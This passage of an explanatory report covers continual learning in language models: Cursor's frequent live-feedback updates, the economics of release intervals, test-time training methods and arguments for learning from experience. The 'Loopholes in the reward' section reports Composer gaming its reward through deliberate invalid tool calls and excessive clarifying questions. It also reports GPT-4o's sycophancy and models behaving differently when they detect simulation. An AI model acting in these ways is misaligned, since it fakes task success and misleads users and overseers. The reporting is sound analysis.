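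There is less evidence that the practice has spread. No large laboratory is known to update its main model from user feedback every few hours. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells tools for specialized models, announced a similar loop in January. In its customer-support example, when staff edit a suggested reply, the edit shows which version they prefer, and a reopened ticket counts as a failure. The announcement reports no results from customers. The company's founder said the goal "isn't to retrain more often" but to make retraining easier and base it on evidence.

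Researchers have tested parts of the idea on a smaller scale. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on one batch of user logs, deployed it on new tasks, then trained it again on the feedback. The model improved both times, but a program simulated the users. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) identifies two obstacles to doing this with real users. Their environments rarely return a numerical reward, and the developer's training servers usually can't reach those environments to retry a task. Its method instead draws lessons from written feedback and trains them into the weights. The first obstacle is smaller for Cursor because it owns the editor its users work in and can see what happens to the code.

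### Loopholes in the reward

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer. In one, Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

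The arithmetic resembles the Tab example. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success, its expected reward for trying is −0.4, while a broken tool call earns zero. Tab is supposed to accept zero by making no suggestion when one probably won't help, but a programmer who has asked Composer to do something doesn't want a broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

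The second case was harder to spot because asking clarifying questions is often good behaviour, as when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Because the reward never penalised asking too many questions, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

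Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such behaviour riskier but also easier to expose. A model that exploits a flaw in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas a real user who wants working code will object, so in their view each attempted hack becomes a bug report. Live training also avoids a problem Cassano describes, in which a model sometimes detects that it is in a simulated environment and behaves differently. Simulated training has plenty of loopholes too. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor warned that training on many synthetic tasks had led to more reward hacking, which it found with automated monitoring.

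As Jackson and colleagues say, the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both of their cases it didn't. Cursor also noticed the excessive questions by monitoring the editing rate, so users' reactions alone may not have been enough.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025 is a harder case for Cursor's argument. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and rash decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Offline tests and A/B tests with a small group of users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert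 testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

Users exposed the problem within days, as Cursor would predict, but they did so through public complaints, not through their ratings, which had helped cause it. A person may like a flattering answer and give it a thumbs-up without learning that the advice was bad. This is less of a problem with code, because a program that doesn't run will annoy the user even if the model presented it politely.

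A faster schedule could make this kind of error worse. OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing its GPT-4o update. A developer releasing every five hours could deploy 14 checkpoints in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before. Each change might be too small for testers to notice. But developers can undo mistakes if they save checkpoints. OpenAI could go back to the earlier version of GPT-4o because it still had the weights.

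### Weeks between releases at the large laboratories

Sullivan (2026), writing for Fast Company, counted flagship releases from the two leading laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic released a model every 46 days on average in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days from July to late September. OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. These averages are based on only eight Anthropic models and six OpenAI models, so one more or one fewer release could change Anthropic's second figure by several days.

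Sullivan also found that the time between wholly new flagships had barely changed at either company. Many of the additional models were cheaper or more specialized versions of earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, for example, are faster, cheaper models with some of GPT-6 Astra's advances. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists release dates that fit this finding. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, with gaps of 57 and 60 days.

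Smaller models can be released more often. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on September 2, three weeks after 3.7 Flash, and was the third Flash model in six weeks, according to Learn Prompting's *New Models From Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI, and an AGI Claim*.

Counts that combine several companies look more dramatic. 新智元 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together went from releasing one model every 73 days in 2023 to one every 18 days in 2026. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) finds that the interval for the major laboratories as a group fell from 38 days to eight over the same years. Segreto warns that such figures can mislead. If five companies each release a model every 40 days, a new one appears every eight days on average. If a sixth company joins them at the same pace, the interval falls below seven days, although none of them is working faster.

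The choice of what to count matters as much. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, lists 12 models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released between October 7 and November 18, or one every three and a half days. But the list includes many smaller models. It has 11 OpenAI models up to the end of September, while Sullivan counted six up to late September.

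Segreto's trend reaches one new model a day by 2029. Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque, quoted by 新智元, expects this by early 2027. Even if Mostaque is right, the daily releases could come from different companies, so a customer who stayed with one company might still wait weeks for a new model.

### A simple calculation of the best interval

A developer has to balance the cost of each release against the cost of serving an ageing model. Suppose each release costs K, for training, testing and deployment. Suppose also that a new model causes no loss on its first day, but that the daily loss from its age grows by d each day, as its knowledge dates and rivals improve. Over T days, the loss adds up to dT²/2. Adding K and dividing by T gives the average daily cost:

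C(T) = K/T + dT/2

The first term falls as releases become less frequent, and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −K/T² + d/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2K/d)

The following figures are invented, and show only how the formula behaves:

| Cost of a release, K | Daily growth in the loss, d | Best interval, T | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $50,000 | 28 days | $1.41 million |
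| $200,000 | $50,000 | 2.8 days | $141,000 |
| $1,085 | $50,000 | 5 hours | $10,400 |
| $20 million | $100,000 | 20 days | $2 million |

The best interval between releases depends on the square root of the cost of a release, so a hundredfold fall in that cost shortens the interval only tenfold. With these numbers, Cursor's five-hour schedule would make sense only if a release cost about $1,100. A developer that waited 57 days instead of the best interval of 28 would pay only 25% more, so the timing of a product launch or a holiday could easily matter more than the calculation.

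In the last row, rivals' progress has doubled the rate at which the model loses value. The developer then releases every 20 days, and its average daily cost rises by about 40%. Every company could end up in this position if they all respond to one another. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook raised a similar concern with Sullivan, asking whether faster releases bring lasting revenue and profit or merely shorten each model's life while computing and safety costs stay high.

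Some evidence suggests that models lose users quickly. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that connects developers' applications to many models. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports Vercel's estimate that a model's use peaks within four weeks of launch and has a "half-life" of about six weeks. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that three quarters of the teams using a model at its peak had moved to another within a month, and that six in ten of those chose a model from a different laboratory. Clubic cautions that the gateway exists partly to make switching easy, so its customers probably switch more than most. Many also keep older models for some of their work. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, about a year old, was still among the four most widely used paid models.

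The formula leaves out the chance that a release does harm. Suppose 2% of releases go badly wrong, and each failure costs $50 million in refunds, lost customers and repairs. This adds $1 million to the expected cost of every release. If a release otherwise costs $20 million, the best interval between releases barely changes, from 28 days to 29. If it costs $200,000, the interval rises from 2.8 days to 6.9. As training and deployment become cheaper, the risk of a bad update becomes the main reason to wait. Smaller updates may fail less often, but a developer has less time to test them.

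The developer's calculation leaves out some costs to customers, such as the cost of repeating their own tests after every change and, for some uses, of getting each version formally approved. The formula also assumes that any release makes the model fully up to date. A five-hour update can correct a habit, but it won't teach the model a large body of new knowledge, so a developer may need cheap updates every few hours as well as expensive ones every few months.

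For Cursor, a new release is partly a way to collect data, because on-policy training needs records from the latest version. Training on such data also seems to cause less forgetting. Cursor may therefore have good reason to release more often than it would need to just to keep its model up to date.

### Where feedback is fast enough

Jackson and colleagues report that programmers usually give Composer feedback within an hour of it suggesting an edit, well inside its five-hour cycle. Much of the feedback is clear because users either keep the code or remove it, and they can usually judge it themselves.

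Code is also unusually easy for a model to practise on before release. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, calls such work "grindable". A developer can give a thousand agents copies of the same software project and have them all try to add the same missing feature. It can't have a thousand agents practise checking out on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Engineers can build imitation websites, but Patel notes that this takes a lot of work. Companies therefore find it harder to train agents to use ordinary websites well enough to be released at all.

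Other work gives feedback too slowly. If the result of a decision takes 30 days to appear, a developer on Cursor's schedule will have released 144 newer versions by then, and the data will come from a model no longer in use. The developer can still train on it, but loses the advantage of on-policy data. A lawyer may not learn for a year that a clause was badly drafted, and other things will have affected the outcome by then.

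Feedback on coding may also become slower. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before the user returns. Users would then give feedback less often, but it would be more informative because they would judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen its update interval for this reason.

Feedback can also be too vague. In the banking experiment from the previous section, Tablan and colleagues compare their simple verdict of success or failure to a customer confirming that a problem is solved, or a manager approving a piece of work. Such a verdict doesn't identify which of 50 steps caused a failure. Cassano calls this problem credit assignment, and says it gets harder as tasks get longer. Even a verdict may be hard to get for management advice or an essay, and a client's immediate satisfaction is the sort of signal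 that misled OpenAI.

Most organizations also have far too little data. Suppose users keep half of all edits and an update raises that by 2.28%, to about 51.1%. A developer would need roughly 30,000 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Cursor can collect these quickly, but a law firm that drafts 50 contracts a week would need about 23 years.

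### The precedent of recommender systems

Companies that choose which videos, posts and adverts to show people have updated their models at short intervals for more than a decade. In *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), Xinran He and colleagues found that training daily instead of weekly reduced prediction error by about 1%. ByteDance's *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender that sends some of its updated weights to the servers about once a minute.

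These systems involve the same trade-off between speed and clear feedback. Someone who doesn't click on an advert right away may still click later, so Xinran He and colleagues had to choose how long to wait before counting the advert as ignored. A short wait gives fresher data but counts some adverts as ignored that are later clicked, while a long wait delays the update.

Recommenders also show how a convenient reward can go wrong. A misleading title can get a click from someone who closes the video a few seconds later. In 2012 YouTube changed its recommendations to favour watch time over clicks. Watch time was harder to inflate with misleading titles, but it still doesn't measure whether viewers are glad they watched.

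Frequent updates suit recommenders better than language models for two reasons. New videos and posts arrive every minute, so an old recommender loses value quickly. And much of a recommender is a large table with separate entries for users and items, so a minute of activity changes only a small part of it. ByteDance can send out the changed entries and update the rest of the network less often. An update to an ordinary language model can affect its answers on any subject, so the developer has much more to test before each release.

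## Can a model update its own weights while it is being used?

Researchers have built models that change some of their own weights while they process text. Most of these designs discard the changes when the text ends, so the next conversation starts from the released weights. A few methods make lasting changes, but they work more like small training runs than like learning during a conversation.

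### One gradient step per chunk

Ordinary inference leaves out the update step. Test-time training puts it back for a small part of the network, which researchers call the fast weights, while the rest (the slow weights) stays fixed. The model reads a text in chunks, and each chunk changes the fast weights by one gradient step:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

Here x_t is the chunk, W_t is the fast weights after the model reads it, η is the learning rate and ℓ is the loss. The model then uses the updated weights to process the text that follows. This is the same update rule as in pretraining, applied to one user's text.

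Many designs choose a loss that teaches the fast weights to store pairs. The network turns each token into a key k and a value v, two lists of numbers, and the loss measures how badly the fast weights return the value when they receive the key:

ℓ = ½‖Wk − v‖², with gradient (Wk − v)kᵀ

Suppose W is a two-by-two matrix that starts at zero, the key is (1, 0) and the value is (2, 1). W returns (0, 0) for this key, so the error is (−2, −1). With a learning rate of 1, one step changes the rows of W to (2, 0) and (1, 0). If a later token has the query (1, 0), W returns (2, 1). A step on a second pair, with key (0, 1) and value (0, 3), fills the other column, so the rows become (2, 0) and (1, 3). W now returns the exact value for each key.

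A third pair has the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both earlier keys, and the value (2.2, 3). The matrix already returns (1.2, 3) for this key, so only the first number needs correcting. After the step, the rows are (2.6, 0.8) and (1, 3). The matrix now returns the correct value for the third key, but it returns (2.6, 1) instead of (2, 1) for the first key and (0.8, 3) instead of (0, 3) for the second. The bakery example showed the same kind of forgetting, but here it happens within a single conversation.

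Attention does a similar job but stores everything separately. It keeps every earlier key and value in the KV cache, compares the current query q with each key, and returns a weighted average of the values. If the model simply uses the product of key and query as the weight, it can rearrange the sum:

Σ (kᵢ·q) vᵢ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The bracket on the right is a matrix of fixed size, so the model can add each pair to it and then discard the pair. This is called linear attention. The first two steps in the example build this sum. In the third, the gradient step adds only the error, while linear attention would add the whole value. With either method, the matrix has four numbers however many pairs are added. The computation per token therefore doesn't grow with the length of the text, but the matrix can't hold more than two unrelated pairs exactly.

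### Titans and Hope

Google's Titans, which appeared at the start of 2025, replaces the matrix with a small network and adds two terms to the update:

S_t = μS_(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

W_t = (1 − α)W_(t−1) + S_t

Google's researchers call the gradient "surprise", because it is large when the fast weights predicted the value badly and zero when they predicted it correctly. The momentum term, μS_(t−1), carries some of that surprise forward, so the text just after an unexpected event also affects the weights. The decay α shrinks what is already stored to make room for new values. With α = 0.1, only about 12% of a stored value would be left after 20 steps. The model sets all three rates for each token.

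Nested Learning, published later in 2025 by some of the same researchers, extends this to several update speeds. Its Hope model has a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. A detail can fade quickly from a fast block, while a slow block can retain a pattern that keeps recurring. In principle the slowest block could change over days, which makes the idea attractive for continual learning. But the published experiments used small models, with at most 760 million weights for Titans and 1.3 billion for Hope.

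Fast weights of this kind may not work as a memory. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, retrained a language model from scratch with the sign of the gradient reversed, so that each step made the fast weights worse at returning the stored values. The model predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 16.19 instead of 16.43. It also did no worse when they replaced the query with the key. When they gave a trained model extra gradient steps, it stored the key-value pairs more accurately but did worse at its task.

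They argue that the slow weights adapt to whatever the fast weights do. If the update stores −v instead of v, the slow weights can learn to supply values with the opposite sign. Liu, Elflein and colleagues prove that a broad class of these designs can be rewritten as a form of linear attention, even when the fast weights form a multilayer network. On this view, the gradient step is a learned way of mixing information from earlier tokens, so describing it as the model studying the text is misleading. Their experiments cover only designs that store keys and values.

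### Learning to predict the text at hand

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) drops the keys and values from the loss and trains the fast weights to predict the next token of the text the model is reading, just as in pretraining. The model attends only to the latest 8,000 tokens and updates its fast weights after every 1,000. These weights are MLP layers, which process each token separately, in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP layer that never changes, which protects what the model learned in pretraining.

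An ordinary pretrained model gains little from such updates. In a toy version of the experiment, they made it only slightly better than a model with no memory of earlier tokens. Tandon and colleagues therefore prepare the starting weights, W₀, for what will happen later. They treat each training text as if a user had supplied it, run the updates, and adjust W₀ to lower the average loss along the way:

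L(W₀) = (1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W_(t−1))

Every W_(t−1) depends on W₀ through the earlier steps, so the training software has to compute gradients of gradients. Before release, the model learns how to update its weights during use, which makes the offline stage more important.

The model, which had 3 billion weights and was trained on 164 billion tokens, predicted long texts better than an ordinary Transformer with full attention, and kept that advantage up to 128,000 tokens. Two other designs with fixed-size memories, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind as the texts got longer. The model also processed a text of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as the ordinary Transformer on an H100. But training on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of pretraining, took 3.4 times as long as it did for the ordinary Transformer.

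Some of the improvement in prediction appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model first updates its weights, so it can't come from learning during use. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialize in the text immediately ahead because later updates will handle the rest.

The speed was measured with one such text at a time, so it doesn't reflect the extra memory needed to serve many users at once. In the version with 760 million weights, 88 million are fast, and each conversation needs its own copy of them. At two bytes per weight, a copy takes 176 MB, so 64 conversations need about 11 GB, compared with 1.5 GB for the whole shared model. Unlike a KV cache, a copy doesn't grow as the conversation gets longer, but the operator loses part of the memory saved by serving everyone from one set of weights.

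### Adding updates to an existing model

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, avoid pretraining a new kind of model. An MLP block ends by multiplying its intermediate results by a matrix, and they make this existing matrix the fast weights. After each chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens, it changes by:

W ← W + ηV̂ᵀZ

Z contains the intermediate results, which serve as keys, and V̂ contains the values to store. Earlier methods usually took the value from the same token as the key, but Feng and colleagues take it from the tokens that follow. For example, if a contract has mentioned Odile Marchand, the update links "Odile" to "Marchand", so the model becomes more likely to produce the surname when "Odile" appears again. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that such an update raises the expected score of the correct next token and barely changes the scores of other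 tokens, while the older choice of value has almost no effect on the correct token's score.

They added the method to three open models and tested them on RULER, a benchmark that asks for details hidden in long texts. The versions with and without updates received the same further training, about 35 billion tokens for the smallest model:

| Model | Length of text in tokens | Without updates | With updates |
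|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4,000 | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64,000 | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 128,000 | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 256,000 | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64,000 | 81.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64,000 | 67.9% | 70.6% |

The gains on long texts are consistent but modest, though they were larger in models trained from scratch. One such model, with 4 billion weights and attention that covered only a limited window, improved from 9.9% to 26.8% on texts of 8,000 tokens, but an ordinary model with full attention reached 38.1% without any updates. Scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed. Feng and colleagues report a negligible loss of speed and little extra memory use.

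They present the method as a step towards continual learning, but they reset the fast weights at the end of every document so that nothing leaks into the next. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) makes this part of the definition, with fast weights that belong to one sequence and slow weights that stay fixed during use. It adds questions about earlier text to post-training, which trains the slow weights to produce more useful fast weights. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) takes the value it stores from the network's own internal representation of the next position, and *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the in-place updates selective. None of these changes would let a model keep what it learns from one week to the next.

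### Why long-context scores say little about learning over weeks

A model can predict a long text well and still be unable to repeat a fact from it. Tandon and colleagues hid a password in irrelevant text and asked their 3-billion-weight model to find it:

| Length of text in tokens | Share of the text that attention covers | Found with test-time training | Found with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
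| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 6% | 99% |

The model found the password about as often as the password would fall within the latest 8,000 tokens by chance, so the fast weights seem to have contributed nothing, although they had improved the prediction of ordinary text. Tandon and colleagues accept this as a consequence of compression, which leaves out details that look irrelevant. That may be fine for following the plot of a novel, but it could also mean losing a detail the user needs later, such as a supplier's phone number.

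Short texts can be just as hard to store. In *Encoding Context into LLM Weights*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the last MLP layer of ordinary models, with no special preparation, on a single invented statement, such as "The registry code of Korvustre Wharf is GC-483." After up to 256 gradient steps, they removed the statement and asked for the code. A Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights answered correctly 1.5% of the time, although the task is almost trivial when the statement is in the model's context.

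Their remedy is to give each text a random label and train the model to recite the text when given its label. The later prompt lists the label and tells the model to treat the corresponding text as part of the conversation. Recall rose to 75.6%, but was only 39.1% and 45.2% with two other wordings of the prompt. On the hardest of three retrieval tests, with texts of about 1,000 tokens, the method found 29% of the hidden items with the same model and 63% with Meta's Muse Glimmer, compared with 100% for both when the text stayed in the context. The models also had trouble separating new information from old. When Wang and colleagues stored a false statement and asked separately for the model's current answer and the answer it would have given before, the 27-billion-weight model got both right at most 36.5% of the time.

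Training loss can hide such failures. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on invented access codes, using one gradient step on an adapter. The loss on the correct answers fell by about 0.5 to 0.7, but the models produced none of the codes, whether they were asked directly, in different words or after a delay. A fall of 0.5 multiplies the probability of an answer by about 1.65, so a correct answer that started at 1% would still be below 2% and would lose to a more familiar one.

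A stronger update raised the smallest model's recall of the codes to 72.9%, but it cut the share of unrelated answers that stayed intact from 97.9% to 9.7%. Such damage isn't inevitable, since Wang and colleagues saw almost none when they changed only the last MLP layer. However, they stored one short text at a time and then reset the weights. For comparison, in Song and colleagues' test, a keyword search over stored notes gave the model what it needed to answer all 48 questions. Ordinary notes have weaknesses too, because in a harder version with decoys, the search did not rank the right note first in any of the 48 cases.

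Song and colleagues also examined the evidence in 24 papers on test-time training and related methods. They place the results of Tandon, Feng and their colleagues at the lowest of three levels, which is adaptation to the text at hand. The highest level requires a model to learn something a user says once, use it later without the original text, accept a correction, and keep its other behaviour unchanged. Most of the reported evidence falls below that level.

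The difference in duration is also large. If an eight-hour day of conversation produces 100,000 tokens, a text of 128,000 tokens covers little more than one working day. Tandon and colleagues take one step per 1,000 tokens, so they prepared their starting weights for at most 128 steps. Twenty working days would need about 2,000 steps, and the fast weights would have to retain what was learned on the first day through all of them.

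### Lasting changes from self-written lessons and documents

Other methods save the changes they make to the weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL, 2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues let a model write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it, and the software trains an adapter on these notes. The software then asks the model questions about the passage without showing it the text. If the answers have improved, the software trains the model to write more notes of that kind, so the model gets better at writing notes it can learn from.

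A 7-billion-weight model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on notes from SEAL. The adapter can outlast the session, but when the team stored one passage after another, the model got worse on the earlier ones. SEAL is also slow. While the model was learning to write notes, each candidate set took 30 to 45 seconds to train on and test. The approach isn't limited to facts, since in a second experiment the model chose how to train itself on a few examples of visual puzzles. In both cases the developer needed questions or puzzles with known answers to teach the model what a good lesson was, and a user's passing remark doesn't come with these.

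Several methods turn a document into an adapter. The most direct is to train the adapter on the document's text, but this can lead to the recall problems described above. Another is distillation, in which the model answers questions with the document in its context, and the adapter is then trained to reproduce those answers without the document. Wang and colleagues object that this needs sample questions covering whatever users may later ask, and much more computation for each document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) does most of this work in advance by training a second network that takes a document and outputs the adapter's weights in one pass.

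An adapter made this way can be saved and reloaded in later sessions. It is best suited to a document that many people will consult, such as a product manual, because the operator makes the adapter once and no longer has to put the text in the context. For the baker's correction about kilograms, a note would take less computation. Song and colleagues count SEAL and several document-to-weights methods as intermediate evidence, because the experiments show that information can enter the weights but don't test corrections or facts that a user mentions only once.

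### In-Cell Learning

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to add knowledge to a released model without changing its file. Developers often release models in a 4-bit format, which stores each weight as one of 16 codes, plus a scale shared by a block of weights. Rounding to the nearest code discards part of the weight's exact value, and In-Cell Learning uses that discarded part to store the new knowledge.

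Suppose a code stands for 0.20 and its neighbours for 0.10 and 0.32. Every number between 0.15 and 0.26 rounds to 0.20, and Liu, Lu and colleagues call this interval the weight's cell. The nearer boundary is 0.05 away, so this weight has room M = 0.05. The method computes the new weight as:

w = ŵ + M·tanh(s·u)

Here ŵ is the stored value, s is a constant, and u is a number that training adjusts through two small matrices, as in an adapter. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, w stays between 0.15 and 0.25 however long training lasts, and rounding it again gives the same code. The real method also leaves a small safety margin. The update is a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 GB for models of about 30 billion weights, and deleting it restores the original model.

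The file stays the same, but the model that people use does not. Its answers change, so tests of the released version don't automatically cover the updated one, as Liu, Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Their claims have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Updated weights round back to the released codes | Proved for frozen scales and precise enough storage; in each of two long runs, one weight out of 1.4 billion still left its cell |
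| An update can store new facts | Measured: 83% to 99% of a set of real facts on published 4-bit models |
| The model can combine the new facts | Measured: it linked facts from separate sentences to answer questions that the training text never answered |
| Updates can follow one another without much forgetting | Measured for six sets of facts, with old material mixed in and the 4-bit file replaced along the way |
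| The cycle can continue indefinitely | Open |
| A model that has learned a software library this way can write working programs with it | Open |
| The updated model can run as cheaply as the 4-bit original | Open; the experiments expanded the weights to 16 or 32 bits |

The fourth row needs the most care, because "without changing the file" describes only the updates between replacements of the file. Each update uses up some of the room in the cells. In tests with 1.7 billion weights, about 78% to 85% of it was left after each set of facts, and Liu, Lu and colleagues estimate that one file could absorb only 2.3 to 3.4 times as much as it learned from the first set. To continue, they round the updated weights to new codes, which restores the room but produces a new file. The 8-billion-weight model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set, but its file was replaced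 this way twice. In the one run with published figures, each replacement changed about a third of the codes.

The model also became worse at learning. In one run, its recall of each new set of facts, measured right after training on that set, fell from 0.761 for the first set to 0.376 for the last. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, dropped by 13.7 points over the cycle. Replay, which mixes samples of old material into the training data, mattered as much here as in ordinary continued pretraining. In an earlier sequence, it raised retention of the first set after five later updates from 19.3% to 84.8%.

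In-Cell Learning also trains the model offline, rather than during use as test-time training does. Its standard recipe goes through a prepared collection of facts 24 times. A company could run it overnight on its own documents and withdraw the result the next morning if something went wrong. That is useful, but it is more like releasing frequent private updates than having a model that remembers a conversation.

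### Duration, content and cost

| Method | After the session | What it held in tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans and Hope | Starts afresh with each text | Information from the current text | A state for each conversation, plus new pretraining |
| Tandon and colleagues | Starts afresh with each text | The general course of a text, but not exact details | Faster reading of long texts, slower pretraining |
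| Feng and colleagues | Reset after each document | Details in long texts, with help from attention | Little loss of speed, but further training first |
| Wang and colleagues | Reset when the context is no longer needed | Short facts and some longer texts, unreliably | Up to 256 gradient steps per chunk |
| SEAL | Can last | Facts from passages, and how to solve some puzzles | An adapter to train for each lesson |
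| Document adapters | Can last | Mostly facts from one document | From one pass to a full training run per document |
| In-Cell Learning | Lasts until someone removes it | Mostly facts | Offline training; cheap serving unsolved |

The evidence in this table is weakest for skills. A model that adapts to a text may pick up its style or subject, but the experiments mostly measure prediction and recall. None tests whether changing an agent's weights over weeks of work makes it better at the job.

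None of these papers reports a widely used product that works this way, which fits the claim in *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* that nobody yet does this at scale.

Whether a model can update its own weights during use depends on what counts as a weight. Liu, Elflein and colleagues note that DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, is mathematically the same as test-time training with a single matrix. Its successor, Gated DeltaNet, is part of Kimi Linear, a model Moonshot has released. Such a model updates a matrix much like the one in the worked example for every token it reads. Engineers treat that matrix as temporary working memory, and it is discarded when the conversation ends. A forecast that "models will update their weights during use" could therefore count as already fulfilled, unless it requires the changes to last until the next session.

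## Could learning from experience take the place of pretraining?

Developers now do more of their training in environments where a model acts and gets feedback on the results. A developer can spend ten times as much on this kind of training and still start from trillions of tokens of text, so the shift does not show that pretraining is on its way out, though people often read it that way. It is harder to say whether learning from experience could make that text unnecessary, and even the researchers who want to move beyond today's models disagree.

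### Practice that stops at release

Agentic training is reinforcement learning on long tasks in which the model uses tools. Software first sets up an environment, such as a copy of a program with a bug. The model reads files, runs commands and edits the code, often over hundreds of steps, and sees the result of each step before it chooses the next. A checker scores the attempt, for instance by running tests that the model hasn't seen. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, according to a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

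If this practice stops at release, train-then-deploy is intact. Cursor's training on live feedback goes further, though it too starts from a pretrained model.

Practice in simulation may also fail to prepare a model for real work. When Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers what technical obstacle could still be holding AI back in 2036, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that models might become extremely good at whatever people put into a training environment while a gap between simulation and reality remained. He thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent. If he is wrong, developers will have a strong reason to let models keep learning after release, which agentic training doesn't allow.

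### The case for starting from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton made the best-known case for learning from experience in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that a model trained on human text can't go far beyond what people already know, and that developers have nearly used up the best human data in fields such as mathematics and programming. An agent that learns from its own actions produces new data as it works, and the data get better as the agent improves.

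"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes an agent that would learn in one continuous stream, which could last for years. Its rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a user's sleep and heart rate if the goal is fitness, instead of a person's opinion of an answer. It would also plan by predicting the effects of its actions, and wouldn't need to reason in human language. Of these features, the continuous stream conflicts most directly with train-then-deploy, because the agent would never reach a final version.

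One of their main examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a system can use practice to go beyond the human data it started with, but AlphaProof also included a pretrained language model, so it doesn't show that practice can replace human data entirely.

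Sutton goes further than the essay. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he argued that predicting text gives a model no goal, because the prediction doesn't affect the world and so can't make an outcome better or worse. The model learns what a person would say, but not what would happen if it acted. It also gets no feedback from the world. When a user's reply is unexpected, the model doesn't adjust its weights to predict better next time. Sutton therefore rejects text prediction even as a first stage, and expects systems that learn from experience alone to overtake it.

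His objection is strong against a model that has only been pretrained. Agentic training answers part of it, because a model whose programs are tested has a goal, which is to pass the tests, and gets feedback from the world on whether it succeeded. A released model still doesn't learn from its mistakes, but this is an argument against fixed weights more than against pretraining.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, illustrated how slowly models learn in a November 2025 interview with Patel by comparing two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks today's models are like the first. He would rather build a system that, like a gifted teenager, doesn't yet know any job but can learn one quickly after release. Many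 copies could learn different jobs, and the developer might then combine what they had learned.

A model that learned quickly from experience after release would no longer have fixed weights, and its copies would differ from one another at least until someone merged them. Developers might still use a large offline run before release to produce such a model, with the aim of teaching it to learn instead of filling it with knowledge. Tandon and colleagues did this on a small scale when they trained their model's starting weights to prepare for later updates.

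Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a different complaint, which is that language models learn from the wrong data. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes:

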